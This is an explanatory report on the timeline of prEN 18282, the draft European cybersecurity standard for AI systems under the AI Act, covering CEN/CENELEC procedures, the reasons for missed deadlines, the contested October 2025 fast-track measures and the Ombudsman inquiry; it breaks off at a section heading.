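# The timeline of prEN 18282, the European cybersecurity standard for AI systems

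## What is prEN 18282, and what must happen before it has legal effect?

prEN 18282 is a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of artificial intelligence. Its full title is "Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems", and its purpose is to help companies comply with one paragraph of the AI Act, the regulation on artificial intelligence that the European Union adopted in 2024. That paragraph, Article 15(5), requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. "High-risk" is a legal label for the categories of system, such as software that screens job applicants, to which the Act attaches its strictest product requirements.

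CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, are producing the standard at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries, including every EU state and some non-members such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. In June 2021 they set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, whose Working Group 5 (WG 5) drafted the text. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft at the public comment stage and becomes "EN" when the standard is adopted.

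The draft of May 2026, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, covers only the part of security that is peculiar to AI, over the whole life of a system. Conventional protection of the surrounding computers and networks still matters but falls outside its scope. Within that scope are five groups of threats:

- Data poisoning: an attacker tampers with the data from which a model learns.
- Model poisoning: an attacker tampers with a pre-trained component that goes into the model's training.
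- Adversarial examples, or model evasion: an attacker crafts an input that makes the model err.
- Confidentiality attacks: an attacker extracts information that the system should keep secret, such as its training data.
- Model flaws: an attacker exploits a weakness in the model itself.

For each group, the draft contains measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. Other clauses cover testing and documentation. A provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) may use a different measure where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. prEN 18282 is separate from EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), an AI security standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

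### Why a voluntary standard matters in law

European standards are voluntary, but some are important because of how the EU has regulated products since 1985. Legislation sets "essential requirements" in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. Article 15(5), for example, requires resilience without specifying which tests to run. Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law, supply that detail. Regulation 1025/2012 (European Union, 2012) set general rules for this arrangement. According to its recitals, legislators should define the requirements precisely so that the standards organisations do not misread them.

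A provider that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats it as meeting the requirements that the standard covers. A provider that doesn't follow the standard can still comply, but it has to show for itself that it meets those requirements.

The presumption of conformity arises only on citation, when the European Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the European Union. In its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, the Commission said that following the standard before citation "does not give presumption of conformity" and has no legal effect. A standard can therefore be complete, approved and on sale without giving a provider the presumption. EN 18286, on quality management, gave no presumption when CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 as the first European standard developed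 to support the AI Act.

Citation also changes the standard's legal status. The Commission's position is that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal; until then it is a private organisation's document. This matters for public access because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024, in the *Public.Resource.Org* case, that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law.

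### From the Commission's request to a published standard

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request. It consults interested parties, then adopts a decision whose annexes list every standard it wants, with the deadline and required content for each. The committees can change little in this list, though they may merge or split items if they give reasons, according to *From policy to practice* (2026), a CEN and CENELEC training course for committee officers. The request then goes to the two Technical Boards (BT), which oversee the committees and have one delegate from each national member. The Boards accept or refuse it by weighted vote, normally within four weeks if they decide by correspondence. For AI, the Commission issued a first request, M/593, in 2023, before the Act existed, and an amended one, M/613, in 2025. The work on prEN 18282 missed the delivery dates in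 both.

Each standard then needs a work item, the entry in the committee's programme that fixes its title, scope and target dates. Since February 2025, the national members in a joint committee have approved work items themselves, without the Technical Boards, as CEN and CENELEC's *Understanding the CEN Standardization process* (2026) explains. The vote is again weighted, and at least five members must commit to taking part. Voting used to last eight weeks. CEN and CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* reduces this to four, with the option of returning to eight, as part of changes that the two organisations were still presenting to committee officers in the autumn of 2026. Once a work item exists, a "standstill" bars the national members from publishing their own standards that would undercut the European one.

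The working group drafts the standard. Its experts come from the national members but serve in a personal capacity, so they do not vote for their countries. Commission officials also attend. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not write the text or vote on it. Seven were registered as observers in JTC 21 at the time of the reply to the Ombudsman. The committee has 68 weeks for its own work on a standard, which it can divide as it likes between the periods before and after the enquiry. Under CEN's *Drafting of European Standards up to Enquiry stage*, the committee's leadership and the head of the working group may move the target dates once, and the committee can give itself another 39 weeks.

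When the working group thinks the text is ready, the chair and secretary of JTC 21 decide whether to send it to enquiry. This requires consensus, which here means no sustained opposition rather than unanimity. If there is no consensus, the national members can decide by majority.

The draft becomes public during the enquiry stage. CEN first gives the CEN-CENELEC Management Centre, the joint office in Brussels, five weeks to edit the text. National organisations then have eight weeks to translate it and prepare. The enquiry itself lasts twelve weeks, during which anyone may comment and each national member votes; a member can ask beforehand for up to four more weeks. The whole stage therefore takes about six months, less than half of which is open to the public. Under the 2026 changes, an enquiry can open with the English text alone, which should shorten the wait.

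### How the votes count

In a joint committee either CEN or CENELEC takes the lead on each standard, and the leader's voting rules apply. The foreword of prEN 18282 refers to the "CEN Enquiry", so CEN leads here. Under CEN and CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a draft passes in CEN if it meets two conditions:

- at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour, and
- the countries in favour have at least 65% of the combined population of all the countries that voted.

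Abstentions are not counted. If 30 of the 34 members voted, at least 17 would have to vote yes, and 17 small countries alone would not meet the population threshold. CENELEC's own thresholds are a simple majority of the votes cast and 71% of the weighted votes.

When the Commission has requested a standard, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all members and once for the "Blue-type" members, essentially those from EU and EFTA countries. The second count follows from a 2022 amendment to Regulation 1025/2012. According to CEN's *Voting policy*, the Blue-type members can approve a standard even if the full membership rejects it. If the full membership approves it but the Blue-type members do not, the result is "pending". The committee then has two weeks to discuss it, and the matter reaches the Technical Board within another two. If the delegates there cannot agree, the Blue-type members decide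 by weighted vote. British, Turkish or Serbian votes therefore cannot get an AI Act standard approved if the EU's own members oppose it.

### After the enquiry

After a favourable vote, JTC 21 must still consider every comment on the text, including those from countries that voted yes, and decide what to do with each. It can delegate this work to WG 5 but remains responsible for the result. This phase has no separate time limit but counts towards the committee's 68 weeks, at least six of which the committee must reserve for it.

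If the enquiry vote was positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes, it may decide by simple majority to skip the formal vote and publish. Under an exceptional measure for AI standards that CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced in October 2025, there is no formal vote after a positive enquiry, and comments are held for the next version of the standard. If there is a formal vote, the committee normally revises the draft first. It can also hold a second enquiry on the same terms as the first. According to CENELEC's *Enquiry*, the committee can also turn the text into a lesser type of document or stop work, but for a standard under a Commission request it cannot do either without the Technical Board.

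The formal vote is a yes or no on the final draft, now labelled FprEN, with the same thresholds as before. In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC's *Enquiry & Formal Vote* (2026) still gave eight weeks for the ballot, after five for editing and five for translation. The version of CEN's *Formal Vote* dated 7 October 2026 now gives four weeks and permits no extension. Under CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a member should reject the final draft only if technical changes since the enquiry have changed its meaning. If the vote fails, the committee can put a modified text to a second formal vote.

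If the vote is positive, ratification follows automatically one month after the result is circulated. The management centre and the committee check the proofs, national organisations translate the text within four weeks, and the centre distributes the finished EN. National members must then adopt it unchanged as a national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

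The periods in the January 2026 training material add up to 119 weeks from approval of the work item to the finished EN, a little over two and a quarter years. This total assumes the committee uses all its drafting time and asks for no more, and it includes the older, eight-week formal vote.

CEN and CENELEC track a standard's progress with numerical stage codes. The first two digits identify the stage, and the last two show how far along the work is within it.

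| Code | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.99 | National members approve the work item |
| 20.60 | The working group's first draft goes on record |
| 30.99 | The committee sends its draft for enquiry |
| 40.20 | The enquiry opens |
| 40.60 | The enquiry closes |
| 45.99 | The committee sends its final draft for formal vote |
| 60.60 | The finished EN becomes available |

prEN 18282 reached 40.20 on 7 May 2026. The next code, 40.60, is easy to over-read: it means that the voting period has ended, and a draft can sit at 40.60 with a negative result or with hundreds of comments still to resolve.

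### The Commission's decision

After publication, the work of CEN and CENELEC is largely over, and the Commission assesses whether the standard fulfils the request and covers the legal requirements. For many products the Commission relies on outside consultants, who examine drafts as early as the enquiry. For the AI Act it has chosen to use its own staff in the AI Office, with support from the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service. If the assessment is favourable, the Commission adopts a decision to publish the reference in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. Regulation 1025/2012 requires the Commission to do so "without delay" but sets no deadline, so this is the only step in the sequence without a scheduled length.

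The Commission can refuse to cite a standard it finds inadequate, but it cannot rewrite the standard, because CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the technical content. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament may still object that the standard does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

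## When was the standard due, and why was it late?

The European Commission originally asked for the standard by 30 April 2025 in its first standardisation request, M/593, which it adopted on 22 May 2023. The deadline is in Article 1 of the German text, *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), which is one of three authentic versions. The AI Act was then still under negotiation, so the Commission was asking for standards to support a law whose wording could change.

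CEN and CENELEC told the European Commission in September 2024 that the work was running significantly late. In January 2025 the Commission circulated its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), which proposed moving the deadline by four months, to 31 August 2025. It adopted the new date only on 23 June, in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), almost eight weeks after the old deadline and ten weeks before the new one. This decision, M/613, began as an amendment but in its final form repealed and replaced the 2023 request. CEN and CENELEC also had two months to submit an updated work programme, which was therefore due at most about a week before the new deadline.

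CEN and CENELEC had already said that work on the standards would run into 2026, Kroet reported for Euronews in April 2025 in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. The article gave the due date as August 2025, but that date was then only in the Commission's draft, and the legal deadline was still 30 April. The Commission nevertheless wrote to JTC 21 on 19 June to stress the importance of keeping to the timeline, and adopted the August date four days later.

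A third date, August 2026, appears in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides that JTC 21's secretariat prepared for national officials. This is probably a mistake, since the decision itself gives 2025, and August 2026 was when the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply before the EU postponed them.

| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Finished standard, under the 2023 request | 30 April 2025 | Missed |
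| Enquiry opens | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
| Finished standard, under the 2025 request | 31 August 2025 | Missed |

The middle row, taken from the project record for prEN 18282, conflicts with the other two. The enquiry was scheduled to open four days before the finished standard was due, but an enquiry alone lasts twelve weeks. WG 5 could have kept to its schedule and still missed both of the Commission's deadlines.

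### A start 30 weeks before the first deadline

The project has the number JT021029 in CEN's system. It grew out of a preliminary work item, a placeholder for a subject that a committee is still exploring. CEN closed the review of that item on 4 March 2024. The preliminary item covered only technical solutions. The formal proposal, which BSI, the British member, put out for comment as *NWIP Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, added organisational solutions and "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is good enough. The proposal is based on the March 2024 text of the AI Act, so it can't have been finished before that month.

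The vote on the proposal had taken place by September 2024, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs this newsletter with a JTC 21 task group, and it is the fullest public account of what the working groups were doing. With the same edition, JTC 21 published its internal dashboard, which already listed the cybersecurity standard as "under drafting" as of 31 August 2024.

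The project formally started a little later. The German record of the CEN and CENELEC project begins on 2 October 2024. A second German record, which begins on 5 November, covers the national project that will adopt the result as DIN EN 18282. The dashboard seems to have listed other projects before their formal approval too. It listed the quality management standard as "under drafting" in August, but CEN and CENELEC approved that project only on 16 October.

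On 2 October 2024, WG 5 had 30 weeks left until the original deadline. The full procedure takes 119 weeks, which would end on 13 January 2027 if counted from that date. The project record of CEN and CENELEC lists a projected publication date of 12 January 2027. The original deadline would have been tight even with a prompt start, since the Commission wanted the standards only 101 weeks after its request.

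Drafting probably began earlier than the formal dates suggest. Experts can write before a project is registered, and JTC 21 warned on its dashboard that a project's official stage is only loosely related to how mature its text is. But more than 16 of the 23 months in the Commission's original timetable had passed before the project formally existed. Part of the reason must be that the law wasn't ready. The proposal was based on the March 2024 text of the Act, so it could hardly have gone to a vote in 2023.

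### How the enquiry slipped by 253 days

The enquiry was planned for 27 August 2025, exactly 47 weeks after the project started on 2 October 2024. This suggests that the date came from adding a standard allowance to the start date, rather than from estimating how long this particular text would take. The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, 253 days late.

CEN normally needs thirteen weeks to edit and translate a draft before an enquiry. WG 5 would therefore have had to finish its text by about the end of May 2025 for the enquiry to open in August. In September 2025 the draft was still with the working group, and according to that month's ETUC newsletter, it would go out for public consultation "shortly". WG 5 was meanwhile meeting with the groups responsible for risk management and quality management. They had to agree on terminology, what counts as a hazardous situation, and how cybersecurity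 risks should fit into the general risk management standard.

By November those talks were over, and WG 5 had sent its draft to JTC 21's leadership and the Commission for a preview before the enquiry, according to the November edition of ETUC's newsletter. The December edition reported that the Commission had identified a series of improvements the draft needed before it could qualify as a harmonised standard. The drafters began what the newsletter called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". They aimed to have a new version before Christmas and to finish resolving comments on it by the end of January 2026.

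The opening date of 7 May suggests that they roughly kept to this plan. If CEN took its usual thirteen weeks for editing and translation, that work began around 5 February, just after comment resolution was supposed to end, so the rewrite did not overrun by much.

The rewrite caused an estimated 12 weeks of the delay, a third of the total. If the Commission had accepted the draft in mid-November and CEN had started processing it at once, the enquiry would have opened in mid-February 2026, still about 24 weeks late. The rewrite's share could be larger, because WG 5 may have submitted the draft some weeks before the newsletter mentioned it, but a good part of the delay predated the Commission's objections.

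The Commission's review is the only cause of delay directly linked to prEN 18282 in the public record. It is less clear what the Commission objected to, since the newsletter doesn't list the improvements. The improvements apparently didn't change the stated scope, which is almost word for word the same in the May 2026 draft as in the 2024 proposal.

Some of the 12 weeks may have been well spent. The Commission told JTC 21 in November 2025 that it would assess every requested standard before its enquiry. A fault found at that point means rewriting the draft, but one found after publication can keep the standard from being cited. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* records that the Commission also pressed for faster delivery of the "long-overdue standards" at that meeting. WG 5 was therefore under pressure to hurry while it was rewriting its draft.

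Two other things specific to this standard may have delayed it, though nobody has publicly named them as causes. The first is coordination with other working groups, whose own drafts were still changing. The draft on risk management had attracted more than 1,300 comments, and its editors only began working through them in September 2025. The second is that the Commission changed its request. The wording WG 5 quoted in its proposal included attacks on "the underlying ICT infrastructure". The 2025 request dropped that wording and required the standard to cover everything in Article 15(5), while taking account of the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products. The published draft leaves out conventional infrastructure.

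### Explanations for the whole committee

The other explanations on offer concern JTC 21's programme as a whole, and it's an open question how far each applies to WG 5.

Those involved cite the difficulty of the subject. In the 2025 request, the Commission called the matters "technically complex and novel". Its January draft had gone further, stating that nobody had previously written detailed test methods of this kind for high-risk AI, especially not for risks to fundamental rights. Adam Leon Smith, whom the dashboard lists as editor of several JTC 21 standards, argues that the regulator asked for standards in areas with no state of the art.

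This seems right for cybersecurity. The nearest international project on the dashboard, ISO/IEC 27090, was unfinished in August 2024 and would offer only guidance on security threats to AI. The introduction to prEN 18282 says that techniques are still evolving and are more mature for some types of system than others. It is hard to write a requirement with a pass mark for a defence that may not work reliably. However, ETSI published its baseline standard on AI security in 2025, so some standardisation in this area was possible, though not necessarily enough to satisfy Article 15(5).

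Standards for older technologies also run late, so the novelty of AI can't fully explain the delay. Smith's own examples of late standards include the cybersecurity standards for radio equipment, which became usable for compliance only in 2025, and a cement standard whose revision has taken more than ten years.

The committee's size is another reason for the delay, because consensus is harder to reach when more people might object. More than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in JTC 21's meeting in Stavanger in May 2025, and over 1,000 more sit on the national committees that follow its work, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. Smith calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. The secretariat asked the national organisations to ensure that their comments were of high quality and reflected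 a national consensus, which suggests that some comments had fallen short.

Neither the size of JTC 21 nor the late start can explain why prEN 18282 is behind the quality management standard, prEN 18286. Work on prEN 18286 began two weeks later in the same committee, and its committee draft drew more than 1,100 comments. Its working group still reached unanimous agreement on 14 October 2025, and the enquiry opened only 50 days behind schedule. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité now lists prEN 18286 as published and prEN 18282 as still under development.

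The difference in subject matter is a more plausible explanation for the delay. Quality management is a long-established field, and the editors could build on several international standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation, although the Commission had found that standard unsuitable for the AI Act as it stood. WG 5 had no comparable model. This is only one comparison, and the two standards had different drafters, so it can't establish the cause.

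In September 2025 the secretariat told national officials that strong interest in AI had brought in many experts who were new to drafting standards. Two months later the Commission's representatives attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. These accounts could both be true, since a committee can have plenty of members but too few who know both how to attack a model and how to write a testable requirement.

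Both explanations have some independent support. AFNOR, the French member, was using EU funding to develop training material for JTC 21 participants, and the group working on datasets was still appealing for contributions in December 2025. But neither the Commission nor the secretariat gave figures for WG 5. Each explanation is also convenient for the party that offers it, since the Commission's leaves out the late legal text and the change of request, and the secretariat's leaves out the quality of the drafts.

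On quality, the main evidence is a review that the Commission carried out in February 2025. It described the exercise in its reply to the European Ombudsman, which the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) dates to 12 February 2026. About a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the Joint Research Centre read all the draft standards for the AI Act. They used the checklist that normally guides outside consultants, which asks, for example, whether a requirement leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether its tests are reproducible, and whether it applies to the product rather than to the competence of the company. The European Commission reported three main problems:

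- Granularity: the technical requirements were not at the right level of detail.
- Interplay: the standards did not fit together properly.
- Structure and scope: there were faults in how the documents were organised and in what they covered.

The Commission did not break these findings down by standard. WG 5's text was presumably reviewed, since the exercise covered every draft, but it had formally been in development for only four months and may have had little content. The finding on interplay between the standards applies to it most clearly, because cybersecurity relates to nearly all the others and WG 5 spent part of 2025 on that problem.

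The review came less than three months before the original deadline, too late to fix serious faults and still deliver on time. The Commission says it was useful because it showed the experts where the gaps were and what was expected of them. That can be only partly true for WG 5, because nine months later the group submitted a draft that it considered ready for enquiry, and the Commission's comments led to a comprehensive rewrite.

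## How did CEN and CENELEC try to speed up the work, and who objected?

CEN and CENELEC began with small administrative changes. In October 2025 they made much larger ones, changing who finishes a delayed draft and what happens to the public's comments on it. Several of the people leading the work protested.

### The measures before October 2025

CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) in April that they were taking "extraordinary measures to streamline development timelines". In its September slides for the Council of the EU, JTC 21's secretariat mentioned shorter administrative processing times and extra resources but gave no figures. Neither measure could do much for prEN 18282 at that point, because WG 5 was still writing the text and faster editing and translation would only help once it had a draft.

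On 30 September the Technical Boards stopped registering new work items that had no direct link to the Commission's request, presumably to keep experts on the overdue standards. They acknowledged that some of the postponed proposals met a market need. According to ETUC's November newsletter, the pause lasts until the enquiries on the requested standards end, and in practice until the responsible working group has dealt with the comments. The pause didn't apply to projects already under way, so in December Working Group 4's programme still included guidance on AI's environmental impact and on ethics training.

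Working Group 2 had itself made a similar choice. To finish the risk management standard sooner, it set aside contributions for a catalogue of risks and planned to return to them in 2026.

### The package of 14–16 October

The two Technical Boards adopted the main package at a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, aiming to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. That target was more than a year after 31 August 2025, the delivery date in the Commission's second request, and later than August 2026, when the high-risk rules were then due to apply. Even if the boards met it, companies would have had to comply for some months without the standards.

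For the most delayed drafts, the new route has five steps:

1. A small group of experts who are already active in JTC 21 finalises the draft.
2. The working group receives the text for information and final comments.
3. The draft goes to enquiry.
4. If the vote is positive, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard without a formal vote.
5. JTC 21 starts preparing the next version immediately after publication, and deals with the enquiry comments there.

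Only six drafts go through the small group, but the rule on skipping the formal vote applies more widely, to the standards that the Commission requested. It is less clear whether the rule is automatic. CEN and CENELEC wrote that the formal vote is "therefore skipped" after a positive enquiry, whereas ETUC described the Boards as "allowing" direct publication, which would leave JTC 21 a choice.

Normally a working group writes the text and settles disagreements by consensus. Here it comments on a draft that the small group has already finished. The announcement doesn't specify who is in the small group, who picks its members, or what happens if it rejects one of the working group's final comments.

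In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission wrote that it had "urged" CEN and CENELEC to remedy the problems in JTC 21. Commission representatives supported the Boards' decisions at the committee's Copenhagen meeting in November 2025, according to ETUC's December newsletter. At the same meeting, JTC 21 presented a new calendar with strict time limits on resolving comments.

### Was prEN 18282 one of the six drafts?

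No public source identifies prEN 18282 as one of the six fast-tracked drafts, and CEN and CENELEC did not list the six in their announcement. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, comes closest to identifying them. It describes the drafts as dealing with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, but does not mention cybersecurity. The trustworthiness framework has two parts, so these subjects would account for at most four drafts if datasets and bias have one standard each, leaving at least two unidentified.

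prEN 18282 was probably not among the six. By November 2025 WG 5 had a complete draft in preview with the Commission, while the working group on datasets and bias did not yet have a working draft of either standard. The conformity assessment standard is a likelier candidate, since JTC 21 had only just relaunched its editorial team in December.

The doubt comes from the rewrite after the Commission's review. ETUC reported that "the drafting team" was redoing the text, but did not make clear whether this meant WG 5's usual editors or a group formed under the October decision. The plan included a period for resolving comments after the rewrite, which looks more like ordinary working group practice than circulating a text for information.

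### The objections

The regulatory news service MLex made the decision public on 22 October in Bertuzzi's *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (2025). Bertuzzi called the suspension of the usual consensus process unprecedented and reported strong opposition from specialists involved in the work.

A letter of protest followed within a day. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) describes the senders as leaders of several of the AI standards, but its summary does not name them or say whether the project leader for prEN 18282 was one of them. They had a stake in the matter, since the small group might take over the drafts they were responsible for and knew best.

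The objectors argued that handing the drafts to handpicked experts broke CEN and CENELEC's own internal rules and went against the core principles of standardisation, above all consensus. They asked the two organisations to bring the consensus process back. CMS also reported that several committee members had warned the measures could have serious unintended consequences, but it didn't say what these would be.

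CEN and CENELEC published a defence on 23 October, the same day that MLex reported the letter. As MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) relates, they did not deny departing from normal practice but called the departure exceptional. CEN and CENELEC gave several reasons why it was still acceptable:

- The measures are temporary and respond to an urgent demand for standards.
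- The small group consists of experts who already take part in the work.
- Every draft still goes to its working group before the enquiry.
- The enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders.

They added that they had consulted the "Annex III organisations", four bodies that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and trade unions in European standardisation. They did not claim in the statement that these organisations had agreed.

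Both sides have a point about the rules. A committee could already skip the formal vote if it had accepted no technical changes, so dropping the vote is not new. Publishing before anyone has resolved the comments is a bigger change, and CEN and CENELEC did not cite a rule that permits it.

On consensus, the project leaders objected that experts would lose control of the drafts. CEN and CENELEC replied that countries would still vote on them, which answers a slightly different complaint. A text that most countries dislike cannot pass, but a vote is a weaker test than consensus. A working group is supposed to continue until nobody sustains an objection, while a draft can get through the enquiry with up to 45% of the votes against it, as long as the countries in favour have a large enough combined population.

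The dispute seems to have eased after that. ETUC's November newsletter mentions only "concerns" among some experts. It reports that the chair of JTC 21, the heads of the working groups and the project leaders had prepared an implementation plan that took those concerns into account, but it doesn't describe the plan. A JTC 21 task group reviews each edition of the newsletter, which may partly explain the milder tone.

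### What does leaving the comments for later save?

Skipping the formal vote stage (18 weeks) and the time for comments (at least six weeks) saves about 24 weeks, minus the time for any editing the text still needs before publication. This estimate uses the stage durations that CEN and CENELEC still used in May 2026.

The saving could be much larger for a contested draft. Three months after the editors of the risk management standard started working through the comments on it, they were still finishing a review of over 400 requests to reconsider the outcome, and the draft had not yet reached its enquiry.

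Much of this work is only postponed, however, because JTC 21 still has to deal with the comments in the next version, which then needs its own enquiry, approval and citation. Companies get a first version earlier, which helps them a lot if the law already applies and they have nothing else to follow. That was the prospect when the Boards met. The case for urgency weakened a month later, on 19 November, when the Commission proposed to make the start of the high-risk rules depend on the availability of standards and other support.

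The main risk of the October rule is that CEN and CENELEC publish a fault they already know about. The postponed comments include all those from outsiders, who first see the draft at the enquiry. If one of these commenters correctly pointed out that a recommended defence doesn't work, the text would still be published unchanged.

If the fault is serious, the Commission can refuse to cite the standard. JTC 21 would then have to revise it and would lose the time saved. This is less likely now that the Commission has decided to assess every requested standard before its enquiry, and its review of prEN 18282 led to a rewrite. But the Commission's staff can still miss faults.

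Companies that use the standard may also set up their testing and documentation around the first version and have to change them soon afterwards. CMS advised its clients to expect early revisions and to concentrate on measures that would still apply afterwards, such as data governance and risk management.

The rule could even make a negative vote more likely. A country that broadly supports a draft but wants one important correction would normally vote yes and attach a comment, because the committee must consider it before publication. If a yes vote means that the comment waits for the next version, voting no becomes the surest way to get the correction into this one. That is an odd incentive in a measure meant to save time, though nobody seems to have raised it in public and it may not have affected any vote.

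### The general reform compared

CEN and CENELEC are now making direct publication normal for all European standards, on stricter terms than those they set for AI. Their reform, *Improving the EN Development Process*, comes in two batches. The first, in the fourth quarter of 2026, mostly shortens waiting times. It cuts the formal vote to four weeks and moves translation into the voting period. If editing still takes five weeks, editing and voting together should take about nine weeks instead of 18. Skipping the formal vote therefore saves less time than it did when the Boards adopted the October package.

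The second batch, planned for the first quarter of 2027, changes what follows a positive enquiry.

| Rule | What happens to enquiry comments | When there is no formal vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procedure | The committee considers all of them before publication | The committee has accepted no technical changes and votes to skip it |
| October 2025 measure for AI | They wait for the next version | The enquiry vote is positive |
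| General reform, from early 2027 | The committee considers all of them before publication | The committee has agreed no technical changes; no vote to skip is needed |

The reform keeps the condition in the ordinary procedure but changes the default. A committee that finds a real fault can still correct it, but doing so requires a formal vote. This answers much of the objection to the October measure. The reform also suggests that CEN and CENELEC did not see postponing all comments as a model for other standards, which fits their description of the postponement as temporary.

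In practice the two rules may be similar. CEN and CENELEC say a formal vote is for changes that "cannot wait for a future revision", so a committee could consider a comment, agree with it and still leave it for later. The committee also has only six weeks after the enquiry to report what it wants to do, which is short for a draft with a thousand comments. If it reports nothing, the management centre goes ahead with publication.

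EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission meanwhile proposed a new Standardisation Regulation in October 2026. The regulation would set clearer deadlines, allow interim documents to support compliance while the full standard is still in preparation, and let other standards organisations contribute to urgent technical work. The Commission expects these measures to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, though its first request for AI standards allowed less than two.

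### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that follows corporate lobbying, made a related complaint about secrecy to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. She opened an inquiry on 26 September. Both dates are before the October package, so her decision does not rule on it. The inquiry covered only the Commission, because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations.

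Corporate Europe Observatory argued that a few large companies dominated the AI standards work and that the public could not see who was writing rules with legal effect. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients. It also wanted the committees' minutes and working documents to be public.

The European Commission replied that it did not have the experts' affiliations. On the platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents, even Commission officials can see only which national organisation appointed an expert. The Commission also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude companies that make AI systems and so remove much of the technical expertise. It answered the charge of industry dominance by citing a JTC 21 survey from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities,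 academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because the independents may include consultants, and the complainant wanted to know who the consultants' clients were.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, she noted that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but not on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

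The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable and was working to involve civil society more. She also found that the Commission subjects standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. The case did not concern the October package, but this finding matters for it because the Commission's review is the main remaining check on a standard that CEN and CENELEC publish with comments unresolved.

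Anjinho nevertheless made a series of suggestions on transparency, and her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards organisations more open. The Commission may soon have stronger means, because its proposed Standardisation Regulation includes transparency and accountability requirements, but the European Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed to them.

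## Where does prEN 18282 stand after its enquiry, and when could it be cited?

The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026 and probably closed on 30 July, but the result of the vote is still not public in early December. If the standard moves at the pace of EN 18286, the quality management standard, the European Commission would cite it around 21 April 2027, a little over seven months before the first of the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

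### The closing date

National records give different end dates for the enquiry. The Serbian standards institute's record, *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (ISS, 2026), shows the draft reaching stage 40.60 (enquiry closed) on 6 July. Three other national members had later deadlines for comments: 9 July in Finland (SFS, *prEN 18282*, 2026), 14 July in Lithuania (Lithuanian Standards Board, *prEN 18282*, 2026) and 15 July in Germany (DIN, 2026).

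All four dates, including the Serbian one, are most likely national deadlines. A national member has to collect its country's comments and agree on a position before it votes, so its deadline must fall before the European one. The Serbian, Finnish and Lithuanian comment periods also started on different days but each lasted exactly 60 days, which looks like a standard allowance for public comment rather than a shared end to the ballot.

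ISS also lists the current stage as a twelve-week ballot, which matches CEN's normal procedure. Twelve weeks from 7 May is 30 July, or 27 August if a member obtained the longest possible extension. The public in these four countries had about two months to comment, which left the national committees the last two or three weeks to settle their votes.

### No public result

Neither the result of the enquiry nor the number of comments is public. The Lithuanian page showed no comments in June, but its comment period still had weeks left. The most detailed public record, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, is a commercial catalogue entry from June 2026, when the enquiry was still open. After EN 18286 had come out, Portail Qualité listed the draft as under development, which is consistent with either a positive or a negative vote.

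The lack of news about prEN 18282 isn't a sign that it was rejected. On 5 December, 212 days had passed since its enquiry opened. EN 18286 was also still unapproved at that point in its own process, on 30 May 2026, and CEN and CENELEC approved it in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

At that pace, they would approve prEN 18282 between 7 December 2026 and 5 January 2027. If they have not approved it by mid-January, it is moving more slowly than its predecessor.

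### The comparison with EN 18286

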